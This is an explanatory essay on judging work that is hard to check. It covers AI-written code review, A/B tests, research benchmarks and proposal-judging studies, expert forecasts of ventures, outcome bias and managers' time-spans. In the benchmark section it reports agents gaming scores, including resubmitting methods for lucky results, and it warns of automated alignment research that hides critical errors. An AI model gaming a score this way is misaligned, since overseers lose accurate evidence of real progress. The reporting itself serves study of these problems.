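When a shop owner asks an agent for a button, the agent will often write the tests too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, point out that such tests are not independent evidence. If the agent misunderstood the request, it may build the wrong thing and then write tests that confirm it. The owner therefore has to check that the tests match the request, as well as checking the code. The paper also reports that agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems are consistently longer than the human ones, so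 a reviewer has more to read for the same feature.

### Are human reviewers still worth having?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that people should stop reviewing most code. On this view, human reviewers approve AI-written code because it looks right and passes the tests, so their approval provides no real assurance. Monperrus adds that they can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. A separate agent should review the code instead, and people would decide only on high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and code for which someone is legally responsible.

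The evidence on human miss rates gives this argument some support. But Monperrus presents no new data, and the only source cited for the claim that people approve AI-written code with little scrutiny is the 2015 report by Czerwonka and colleagues, which is about code written by people. The claim also doesn't fit METR's maintainers, who rejected a large share of the AI-written changes they reviewed even though they knew these had passed automated tests.

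These reviewers were unusual because they were experts on the projects and METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly. Their decisions show which problems tests miss but a careful, knowledgeable person can notice in a finished change. A busy colleague who is new to the code would probably notice less. The decisions don't show whether a reviewing agent would notice as much, and Monperrus lists comparing agents with human reviewers at finding defects as research that still needs doing.

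## Can a reviewer tell whether the right thing was built?

METR asked its maintainers whether each change was good enough to merge, not whether the project should have spent time on that problem. For the bookshop, the second question is whether the "save for later" button makes visitors more likely to buy. The owner can try to answer it by predicting what customers will do before the developer starts, or by watching them after release. Experienced people are bad at predicting this, even for features whose effect a few weeks of data can measure.

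### Judging a feature before anyone uses it

The LessWrong programmer often couldn't tell whether a feature was the right one without seeing the full project plan. The plan helps, but it mostly contains someone else's guesses about the users. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, another reader imagined a customer who orders an app with only vague ideas about its design. The programmer explains how the app works, and after a lot of back and forth the customer realises that it isn't what they wanted, but may still not know how to ask for what they do want.

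After release, the owner can see how the button performs, but simply comparing sales before and after the release can mislead. If the button appears in late November and sales rise in December, the rise is probably due to people buying books for Christmas.

### How an online experiment works

Large websites avoid this problem with controlled experiments called A/B tests. The site randomly assigns each visitor to the old or new version and shows them the same version whenever they return. Both groups shop in the same weeks and see the same prices, so the new feature is the only systematic difference between them.

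Suppose that 3% of the bookshop's visitors currently buy something, and the owner would like to detect a rise to 3.3%. (These figures are invented too.) A common rule of thumb gives the number of visitors needed for each version as

16 · p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the current share of buyers and d is the change to detect. With that many visitors, the test has about an 80% chance of noticing a real change of that size. Here the formula gives about 52,000 visitors per version. A large retailer might get them in an hour. A shop with 1,000 visitors a day would need about three and a half months, and to detect a change half as big it would need more than a year.

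After the test, the owner can estimate whether the button was worth building, which before the release could only have been a matter of opinion. Say 1,560 people buy with the old version and 1,716 with the new one. The estimated gain is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.51. Giving everyone the button would then add about three orders a day. At £4 profit per order, those orders would cover the £1,200 of developer time spent on the button in 100 days, or anywhere between two months and a year allowing for the uncertainty.

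### How often experts choose ideas that work

Companies that run many of these experiments can compare what their staff expected with what happened. In *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009), Kohavi and colleagues reported that only about a third of the well-designed experiments meant to improve a key measure did so. In later accounts, Kohavi said that about half of the remaining ideas made no clear difference and about half made things worse.

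Other published rates are lower. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) lists about 15% at Microsoft's Bing, 10% at Netflix, Booking.com and Google's advertising business, and 8% for search at Airbnb. These rounded figures come from the companies themselves, mostly for mature products whose teams had already made the easy improvements. A small shop with a clumsy checkout might do better.

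Somebody had thought each of these ideas worth building and testing, so the rates show how often approved ideas fail. The miss rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many bad ideas the same teams rejected earlier. But if two thirds or more of approved features don't achieve their purpose, a reviewer who approves a button because the idea sounds sensible has learned very little about whether it will work.

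Choosing poor ideas beforehand also makes the measurement afterwards less trustworthy. A test might detect 80% of real improvements and wrongly report an improvement for 2.5% of useless ideas. If 10% of 1,000 ideas really help, the test will pick out 80 good ideas and about 22 useless ones, so more than a fifth of the apparent successes are false. If a third of the ideas help, only about 6% are false.

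### What the experiment leaves out

The bookshop's test measures purchases over a few months. Some customers may use the button to put off buying until the next spring, and the test would count those delayed sales as lost. Others may try the button because it is new and soon forget about it. The owner could withhold the button from a small group of visitors for a year, but visitors are hard to track for that long because they change phones or clear their browsers.

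A short-term measure can even improve when the product gets worse. Kohavi and colleagues described a bug at Bing that gave some users very poor search results. During the test, searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because those users had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Anyone who judged by those numbers would have kept the bug. Bing's managers knew from outside the experiment that users who get bad results eventually leave.

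The test also compares only the versions that someone built. The owner can't learn from it whether extending the existing wish list would have worked better than adding a new button, or whether the developer should have spent those three days on the search page.

### A hundred workers and one failed product

Wentworth's example of a product that needs 100 workers to do their parts correctly is a harder case, because the company gets only one attempt and can't tell from a failure whose part was faulty.

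The worker who made one connector learns little when the product fails. Suppose the product has 100 parts and works exactly when all of them are sound, and each part independently has a 1% chance of being faulty. The product then works about 37% of the time (0.99 to the hundredth power). A failure raises the chance that the connector was faulty from 1% to only about 1.6% (0.01 / 0.63), so it should barely change what anyone believes about that worker. Success would be far more informative, since in this example it proves that all 100 parts were sound.

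Testing the parts separately can solve the problem if each part has its own standard that someone can check outside the finished product. Suppose a test catches 90% of faulty parts and wrongly rejects 2% of sound ones. Applied to all the parts of a failed product, it would reject three or four on average. Fewer than half of those would be faulty, but the list is short enough to examine closely. Wentworth is right that such an investigation can be a large project in itself, particularly if the launch destroyed the parts, but it takes much less work if the company tested each part before assembly and kept the results.

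Separate tests don't catch the problem when each part meets its standard but the parts don't fit together. The bookshop's new search page might send prices to the checkout without tax, while the checkout is built for prices that include it. Both pages would pass their own tests, and the shop would undercharge every customer. The mistake is in what the two developers agreed, or failed to agree, and only testing the pages together would reveal it.

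Software has an advantage over Wentworth's product because its owner can usually run it again with some parts switched off. If the shop's redesign lowers sales, the owner can randomly give visitors the old or new search page and, independently, the old or new checkout. Each visitor counts towards the estimates for both pages, so testing the two together takes no more visitors than testing one, unless the owner also wants to know whether the pages affect each other. A company can't test its decision to sell online this way, nor can most researchers test their choice of topic.

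### Research with a score to improve

Research rarely has an equivalent of the shop's sales figures. Wentworth gives the example of a paper on how a protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for statistical tricks or clumsily faked data, but one paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether its result is basically right. Some research problems do have benchmarks, standard tests that score every attempt. Two projects that Anthropic researchers published in August 2026 suggest that AI systems perform very differently with and without a benchmark.

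In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours and could see what the other agents had found.

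Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 25% on another would score 40%. If it made no progress on a third, its score would be zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

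For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these faults each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage. Chen and colleagues implemented each human idea as written, and its author never saw a score or had a chance to revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead is luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

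On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage. The scoring was strict, since one benchmark without progress was enough for a zero. Still, experienced people had chosen these ideas in their own field, and many did no better than the typical feature in an online experiment. The agents may not have been better at choosing ideas, but they could be wrong many times because each mistake took half an hour of training and they found out straight away.

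Agents can also exploit a score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method because random variation might give it a higher score. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over to other tests.

### Research proposals with no score

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgements of which of two research proposals is better, before any experiment is run. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

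Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussing the proposals in pairs didn't help overall, as researchers then agreed with those from the other pair 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for judgements that a researcher held with "strong" confidence after discussion.

For their test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

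The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. But general progress in AI has not obviously carried over to this test. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues point out that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

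The gap between 60% and 77% understates how hard the task is, because the 92 pairs are the ones where an expert saw a large difference. To see what agreement implies about accuracy, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently identifies it with probability a. Two experts then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 77% means that a, the chance that a researcher picks the better proposal, is about 87%, so even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. For ordinary pairs, where agreement was 53%, a is about 62%. An experienced researcher would therefore pick the worse of two ordinary proposals almost four times in ten, assuming that one of them is actually better.

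There may not always be a right thing to build. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to study why researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work. Running the study could settle some of these disagreements. In 21%, they disagreed about how much importance, novelty and practicality should count, which no experiment would resolve. Another 17% came from someone misreading the proposal, which more careful reading would fix.

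On LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not, and that people did no better than chance without discussion. One of the test's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion.

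The models also had trouble comparing proposals that answered the same research question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that when two proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points. This weakness may be fixable, but 18 pairs are too few to say much about it.

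Other tests of research proposals also rely on an outside standard. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 real proposals to test whether models can spot unsound methods before anyone spends money on them, and derived the labels from reviewers' opinions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares over 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and methods to the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals were AI-written, gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The paper treats this as evidence that the ideas were weak rather than overlooked. That is plausible, but the reviewers' ratings were also predictions, and experts who agree with one another can all miss the same thing.

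### Choosing experiments by their results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested research judgement without asking experts for their opinions. It gave AI models eight open-ended machine learning problems. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, did the programming. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

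The main measure is the computing time needed to reach a given result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. So on these problems, it chose experiments better than the best of a few experts, within months of other models failing to choose between proposals.

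Predicting an experiment's result was still difficult. Jaffe and Sherburn showed models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier scores from the same run, and asked them to predict the next score. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of simply guessing that the score wouldn't change and the best that random variation would allow. A model that can run the experiment doesn't need to predict its result so well.

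The models also had weaknesses that the final scores don't show. The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human ones.

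### How much does an agreed measure explain?

The results with and without a score aren't easy to compare. Chen and colleagues' agents had to invent methods and could test them, whereas the models in *TASTE* chose between finished proposals and couldn't test anything. The human competitors also worked under different conditions. They never saw a score in Chen and colleagues' study, and in *TASTE* they had a discussion that the models didn't get.

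A difference in the models' general ability can't explain this, however, because Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents that beat the human ideas and also scored indistinguishably from chance on *TASTE*. It found good methods when it could try them and see a score, but apparently couldn't tell from the text which of two proposals was better.

Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to isolating the effect of the measure. For four of their problems, they made a version in which the model knew that a score existed but not how they calculated it, and never saw one during the run. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. The models' efficiency therefore roughly halved, but with only four problems the drop could be chance. The human experts had seen their scores, so the lower figures also understate how the models would compare with people under the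 same restrictions.

If that estimate is about right, a visible measure matters a lot, but other things matter too. Both models kept working without it by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. Both models could still run experiments and learn from them, which nobody in *TASTE* could do. That ability probably accounts for much of the contrast, along with having a measure of whether an experiment worked.

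Even in the version with a hidden score, Jaffe and Sherburn decided in advance how to score the results and chose the problems, so the models never had to decide what was worth studying. One of the creators of *TASTE* is unsure whether good judgement in research with clear measures will carry over to research without them.

Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that score better on them, and people refine the best methods. This leaves people with the hardest judgement, because a benchmark can be a poor measure of what they want, as Bing's revenue was. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of research that looks convincing but contains critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would leave everyone confident that an unsafe system is safe. A benchmark protects against such errors only if someone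 thought to test for them, because otherwise the agents have no score to improve.

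## Can a strategy be judged, even afterwards?

Anyone judging a strategy faces four obstacles: few comparable cases, long delays, results mixed with luck, and no view of what the rejected option would have brought. No benchmark scores the bookshop's decision to sell online, and the owner has made only a handful of decisions this large to compare it with. If the shop earns more after five years, the decision may have been a good one, or a rival may have closed. The owner could have spent the same money on a second shop, and will never know whether it would have earned more or gone bankrupt.

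### How many decisions would it take?

Imagine a good strategist who picks the better of two options 60% of the time, and a useless one who is right 50% of the time, as if tossing a coin. Suppose also that someone eventually finds out for certain whether each choice was right. The number of independent decisions needed to tell the two apart is roughly

n = [(1.645 · √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 · √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]².

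The 1.645 limits the chance of crediting the coin-tosser with skill to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of recognising the good strategist. The square roots measure how much a single result varies by chance. The part in square brackets comes to about 12.35, and squaring it gives an n of about 153.

Someone who makes two such decisions a year would need about 76 years. After ten years and 20 decisions, the good strategist will be right 12 times on average, but a coin-tosser has about a 25% chance of doing at least that well. If an employer initially thought a new strategist was equally likely to be good or useless, a record of 12 out of 20 should raise their confidence that the strategist is good only from 50% to 60%.

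Large differences show up much sooner. Fewer than 20 decisions are enough to distinguish someone who is right 80% of the time from someone tossing a coin. A long career can therefore reveal exceptional judgement, but not a moderate advantage that would still be worth a lot to a company.

Luck makes the task far harder. Suppose a right choice turns out well 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, and the employer sees only the outcomes. The good strategist then gets good results 54% of the time and the coin-tosser 50%, and by the same formula the employer needs about 960 decisions to tell them apart. More are needed if the results aren't independent, and one recession can spoil several of a company's plans at once. If each result takes five years to arrive, the employer has to decide whether to promote someone long before most of the evidence is in.

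### Good decisions with bad results

With so few results to go on, a judge could look at how well someone reasoned, given what they knew at the time. This is hard once people know the result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students read descriptions of medical decisions and rated the thinking behind each from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had faced the same odds. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.7 points. When the last eight students were asked whether the outcome should count, seven said no, but those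 seven showed the bias too.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people and found an effect of about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, up from 0.2 to 0.5 in the original. The difference in design probably explains part of the increase. The students in 1988 rated both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their first answer, whereas in the new experiment different people rated the successes and the failures. The effect was 0.64 standard deviations even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

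Baron and Hershey also tested whether seeing the result of the rejected option changes how people judge a decision. They asked 40 students to rate choices between gambles, this time on a scale from −30 to 30. In one, a man could have $200 or an 80% chance of $300. If he took the $200, students rated his decision 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. So even if the bookshop's owner could learn what the second shop would have earned, knowing it might distort their view of the original decision.

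Outcomes do carry some information about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Results also help people correct their estimates of the odds, but only over a series of similar decisions, which strategists rarely have.

### Paying executives for the oil price

A company's board has more at stake than a student and might take more care to separate skill from luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, studied the pay of chief executives at the largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. These companies' profits depend heavily on the price of oil, which no American executive controls. For instance, the price fell sharply at the end of 1985 because Saudi Arabia decided to produce more.

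Bertrand and Mullainathan first estimated how much of each company's performance came from the oil price, and then how pay responded to that part alone. If boards paid executives only for what they had contributed, pay wouldn't respond to that part. But pay rose by about 0.38% when shareholders' wealth rose by 1%, and by about 0.35% when the 1% rise came from the oil price. The second estimate is imprecise, but the pattern was similar among 792 large companies in many industries, where the measures of luck were exchange rates and each industry's average performance.

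Anyone can look up the price of oil, so boards may recognise luck and still reward it. Bertrand and Mullainathan suspect that many chief executives in effect set their own pay, and that shareholders are less likely to notice a large pay packet in a good year. In support of this, each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23–33%. An oil boom might also raise what other companies would offer the executive, so that the board has to pay more to keep them, but that should apply just as much to companies with a large shareholder on the board. Whatever the reason, an executive's pay is a poor guide to the quality of their strategy, even when the luck is public and easy to measure.

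### Can experts pick successful ventures?

New businesses make a better test of expert judgement because researchers can follow hundreds of similar cases, including those the experts would have turned down. The experts' performance in these tests ranges from impressive to useless.

A mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sends a short summary of each new business idea to an average of over 100 experienced entrepreneurs and executives. These mentors decide whether they want to help without having met the founders. *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) compared the level of interest in 652 ideas with what became of them. The founders never learned how many mentors had been interested, and each idea started with only two to four mentors, so a popular idea got little extra help. About 22% of the ideas led to a business with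 regular sales. An idea that attracted one standard deviation more interest was 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so, a real but modest advantage.

The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), covers 537 ventures and 251 experts. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer websites and apps, or business software. An online bookshop would belong to the second group. Perhaps the success of a new medical device depends more on whether the technology works, which an expert can partly judge from a summary, while the success of a website depends more on whether people want to use it.

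The result most favourable to experts comes from a Canadian service that inventors paid to assess their product ideas. An analyst spent five to seven hours rating each idea on 37 criteria, and a group of analysts then agreed on an overall grade from A (recommended for development) to E (stop). *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) traced which ideas earned any sales revenue.

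| Grade | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

In the earlier period, the analysts gave one of the top three grades to 45 of the 60 ideas that reached the market. But they were far too optimistic, because 103 of the 148 ideas with those grades failed. In the later period, they gave one of the top three grades to only 14 of the 40 successful ideas, so the early result may be partly due to luck or to a way of grading that didn't last. The inventors knew their grades, and some may have given up because of a D. But among the ideas that reached the market, those with an A or B earned better returns than those with a C or D, which is harder to explain by discouragement.

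The analysts had little chance to learn from their mistakes. They heard about results mainly from newspaper articles they happened to find, and until 1997 they received no figures on how many of their ideas had succeeded.

The least encouraging result came from a Nigerian competition for young entrepreneurs, in which twenty trained judges scored anonymous business plans. The plans averaged 13,000 words, and judges usually spent 30 to 45 minutes on each. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, by McKenzie and Sansone, compares the scores with data on more than 2,100 of the applicants three years later. The scores did not predict business survival, sales or profits, either for grant winners or for other applicants. Winners with higher scores employed more people, but they had also received larger grants, and the link was no longer clear after adjusting for grant size.

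The judges may have had a harder task than the Canadian analysts, because an earlier screening had already cut nearly 24,000 applications to 6,000. Experts may be better at rejecting hopeless plans than at ranking the rest. Statistical methods didn't do much better. Even the best models, some of which had access to 566 facts about each applicant, typically identified only about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth.

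### Forecasts for thirty crowdfunding projects

AI models did better than people in a recent contest to predict how much money new ventures would raise. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. About twenty language models, 346 managers and three investors with business-school training judged the projects from the same anonymous 500-word summaries. The researchers registered all the forecasts before anyone knew the results.

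The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 79% of all possible pairs in the right order. The best investor got 67% right and the worst 52%, while the managers' combined ranking was right for 56%. The comparison favors the models because it compares the best of twenty models with the best of three investors. The gap between Gemini and the best investor could also be due to chance (p = 0.063), since 30 projects are too few to separate judges of similar ability. The models date from 2025, so current ones might do better.

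The contest also shows why the share of correct choices can be misleading. The managers' five favourite projects raised 85% as much money as the five most successful ones. The best investor's five raised only 50% as much, even though that investor ranked the projects more accurately overall. One project raised more than a third of all the money, so the amount raised by anyone's top five depended heavily on whether they had picked it. Similarly, a strategist who is usually right about small matters can do worse than one who is right once about something big.

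Kickstarter projects finish within weeks, and everyone can see how much they raised. Csaszar and colleagues note that many strategic outcomes are rare, slow and noisy by comparison, and often depend on how well the company carries out its plan. The contest is good evidence that AI can predict what buyers will support, but weaker evidence on whether anyone can judge a decision like the bookshop's.

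### When the judge doesn't know what they want

All these studies have a definition of success, such as sales or money raised. The LessWrong programmer, who admitted not knowing their own values, doubted that people have such a definition at the highest level. The programmer thought the same confusion arises in ordinary life, when people wonder whether they were right to move to another country or change jobs.

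The other forum member replied that people can recognise a good situation much more easily than they can create one. They quoted *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), a blog post by Beren Millidge, which argues that for AI systems too, judging outcomes is probably easier than achieving them. One reason it gives is that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they help to train.

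The reply seems right for clear cases. The bookshop's owner can recognise bankruptcy as a bad result without knowing how to avoid it. The forum member also mentioned social reformers, who can see that a custom is harmful and then wrongly assume that designing a better one will be just as easy.

The evidence from reward models is weaker. A small model may predict people's ratings well, but if people are confused about what they want, it will learn the same confusion. The reply is also about recognising good situations, but someone approving a strategy has to judge an action before knowing where it will lead. Another reader pointed out that even someone who knows exactly what they value can find it very hard to work out whether an action will do more good than harm.

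The programmer's doubt matters most when each option is better in some way. Suppose that after five years, online sales have doubled the bookshop's profit, but few people come in to browse. The owner, who opened the shop to talk to readers, now spends most of the day packing parcels. More sales figures won't settle whether this is a success. The owner may also have come to enjoy the quiet, and would then be judging the decision by different preferences from the ones they had when they made it.

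Neither side offered a test, but the owner could try a simple one. Before deciding, they could write down several ways the shop might look in five years, rank them, and rank them again a month later without looking at the first list. If the order changes a lot, the owner needs to think about what the shop is for before comparing plans. If it stays the same, unclear values are probably not the main problem, although the owner might still feel differently after living with the result. With several owners, the lists would also show where they disagree about what they want. Such disagreement is common even over much smaller choices, such as the research proposals in Baig and colleagues' study.

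### What the owner can still check

Even a single owner can check parts of a strategy. The plan to sell online might assume that postage costs less than £3 an order, that a fifth of regular customers would buy from the website, and that large retailers won't undercut the shop by more than 10%. The owner can check the first assumption today by getting a quote and the second, roughly, by asking customers. The third will take longer to check, but if it is written down, the owner will at least notice if it turns out to be wrong.

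A written plan also helps with outcome bias. It records what the owner knew at the time, so a later reviewer has less reason to judge the decision by its result. Better still, the owner could show the plan to someone who doesn't know the result.

The owner can add forecasts with dates and probabilities, such as a 70% chance of at least 300 online orders in the first December. A common way to score a forecast is

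(probability − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The 70% forecast would score 0.09 if the orders came in and 0.49 if they didn't, while someone who always said 50% would score 0.25 every time. Ten forecasts for each of two decisions a year would produce 20 results a year instead of two. These results wouldn't be independent, because a bad winter could spoil most of them together. An owner could also forecast orders accurately and still choose the wrong strategy. But the forecasts would soon show whether the owner is regularly too optimistic, which the Canadian analysts had no good way of finding out.

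It also helps to agree in advance on early signs that the plan is failing. The owner might decide to close the website if it gets fewer than 100 orders a month by the end of the first year. Someone who sets the minimum only after seeing the figures can easily persuade themselves that 60 orders are a promising start. The minimum has to be hard to reach by accident or at a loss, since the shop could get 100 orders a month by selling every book below cost. Some good plans start slowly, so a strict minimum will occasionally end one that would have worked.

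None of these checks shows what the second shop would have earned. Before spending the money on either plan, the owner could learn a little about that by renting a market stall in the next town for a few weekends and offering a hundred titles online at the same time.

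## How do managers control work they cannot check?

Managers regularly delegate work they couldn't judge step by step, and some they can't judge for years. They control this work by choosing how long to leave people alone, what to measure, whom to hire and which problems to take back. Research on organisations describes these choices in detail but rarely measures how much bad work managers miss.

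### How long before poor work shows?

Elliott Jaques, a psychologist who advised the British metal parts company Glacier Metals, ranked jobs by how long someone can use their own judgement before slightly substandard work comes to light. He called this the time-span of discretion. He wanted a measure that could compare any two jobs, such as a foreman's and a vice-president's, because the company kept having disputes about pay. Laner, Grossman and Baker tried the method in several Californian factories and evaluated it in *Measurement of Responsibility* (1969).

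One of Jaques's examples is a clerk who checks invoices. The manager finds it hard to say how many the clerk should check in a day, so the interviewer starts with extremes. One a day would be far too slow and a thousand would be impossible. After a few more questions, they settle on 30 to 35. A clerk who checks only 28 or 29 will be 10 to 20 invoices behind after two weeks, which the manager may just notice. The manager may need another week or two to be sure, so the time-span is about four working weeks.

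Some simple statistics, which aren't part of Jaques's method, help to explain the wait. Suppose the clerk's daily total varies by chance with a standard deviation of s invoices, and the average is d invoices too low. After n days the total shortfall is nd, while chance variation is about s√n. The shortfall is twice as large as the chance variation when

n = (2s / d)².

If s is 3 and d is 1.5, that takes 16 working days. A shortfall half as large takes 64 days. Slightly poor judgement can therefore stay hidden much longer than bad judgement, even when someone counts the output every day.

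Many people, especially managers, have several tasks under way at once. For them, Jaques's later method measures the longest task from its assignment to its planned completion. *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations* (Worth and Brooks, 1983) reproduces Jaques's table of typical spans. The spans range from less than three months on the shop floor, through two to five years for the head of a medium-sized business, to 20 years or more for the head of a large corporation.

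Worth and Brooks tried the method on a small number of American Army and Coast Guard commanders. Company commanders' longest tasks most often lasted three months, battalion commanders' one year and brigade commanders' two years. These figures fit Jaques's table, though mostly at the lower end of each range. *Senior Leadership Performance Requirements at the Executive Level*, by Jaques, Clement and colleagues, drew on interviews with 68 Army generals and senior civilians. Many three-star generals looked 12 to 15 years ahead, and some interviewees wanted the Army as a whole to look even further.

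The time-span corresponds to one of the four meanings of "harder to check", the wait before anyone knows whether the work was sound. It doesn't measure how much poor work is never discovered. The later version doesn't measure even the wait very well, because the planned completion date can come long before anyone knows whether the work was sound. The bookshop's redesign could finish on time and lose customers for a year before the owner realised why.

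Relying on the longest task also means that missing a single task can distort the result. Laner and colleagues describe a plant manager whose tasks in running the plant took at most 18 months, but who occasionally did planning work that took up to five years. An interviewer who didn't hear about the planning would underestimate the time-span by 70%. The longest task may not be the most important one either. For Worth and Brooks's company commanders, the longest task was usually managing the quarterly supply budget, but they worried much more about preparing their units for combat.

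Different interviewers can also get different answers. For jobs in which people do one task at a time, Laner and colleagues knew no analyst who would defend even their own results with complete confidence. In *Classification of Jobs into Levels of Work* (Jordan, Mills and colleagues, 1992), two psychologists did agree in 13 of 16 cases. But the psychologists were rating students' activities and in practice were choosing between the two lowest levels, so they would have agreed about half the time by guessing.

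Glacier's workers refused to let the company set their wages by time-span. People in lower-level jobs with the same time-span also disagreed widely about fair pay, probably because they thought skill and effort should count too. Some of Jaques's followers made much larger claims. Ivanov's *Summary of Scientific Critiques of a General Theory of Managerial Hierarchy* presents the levels as stages of mental capability that people reach at predictable ages, which measuring the length of tasks can't establish.

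Laner and colleagues preferred to look for other measures of responsibility. One candidate was the total resources, including staff time, equipment and supplies, that a subordinate can commit before the manager checks whether they are being used well. By this measure, a purchasing officer who can spend a million pounds in a week would rank above someone who takes a year to write a small report.

### Watch the work, measure the result or choose the person

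Ouchi (1979) argues in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* that what a manager should do during a long time-span depends on whether the manager understands how the work produces its result and whether anyone can measure that result.

The manager of a tin can factory understands the process completely. If the workers and machines follow the right steps, good cans will come out, so the manager can just watch the work. In a fashion boutique, nobody can write down the rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but the owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and leftover stock. The managers of the Apollo moon landings could use either method, since they could specify every step and would know whether the astronauts had returned. They had hundreds of controllers watch the steps because they could not accept even one failure.

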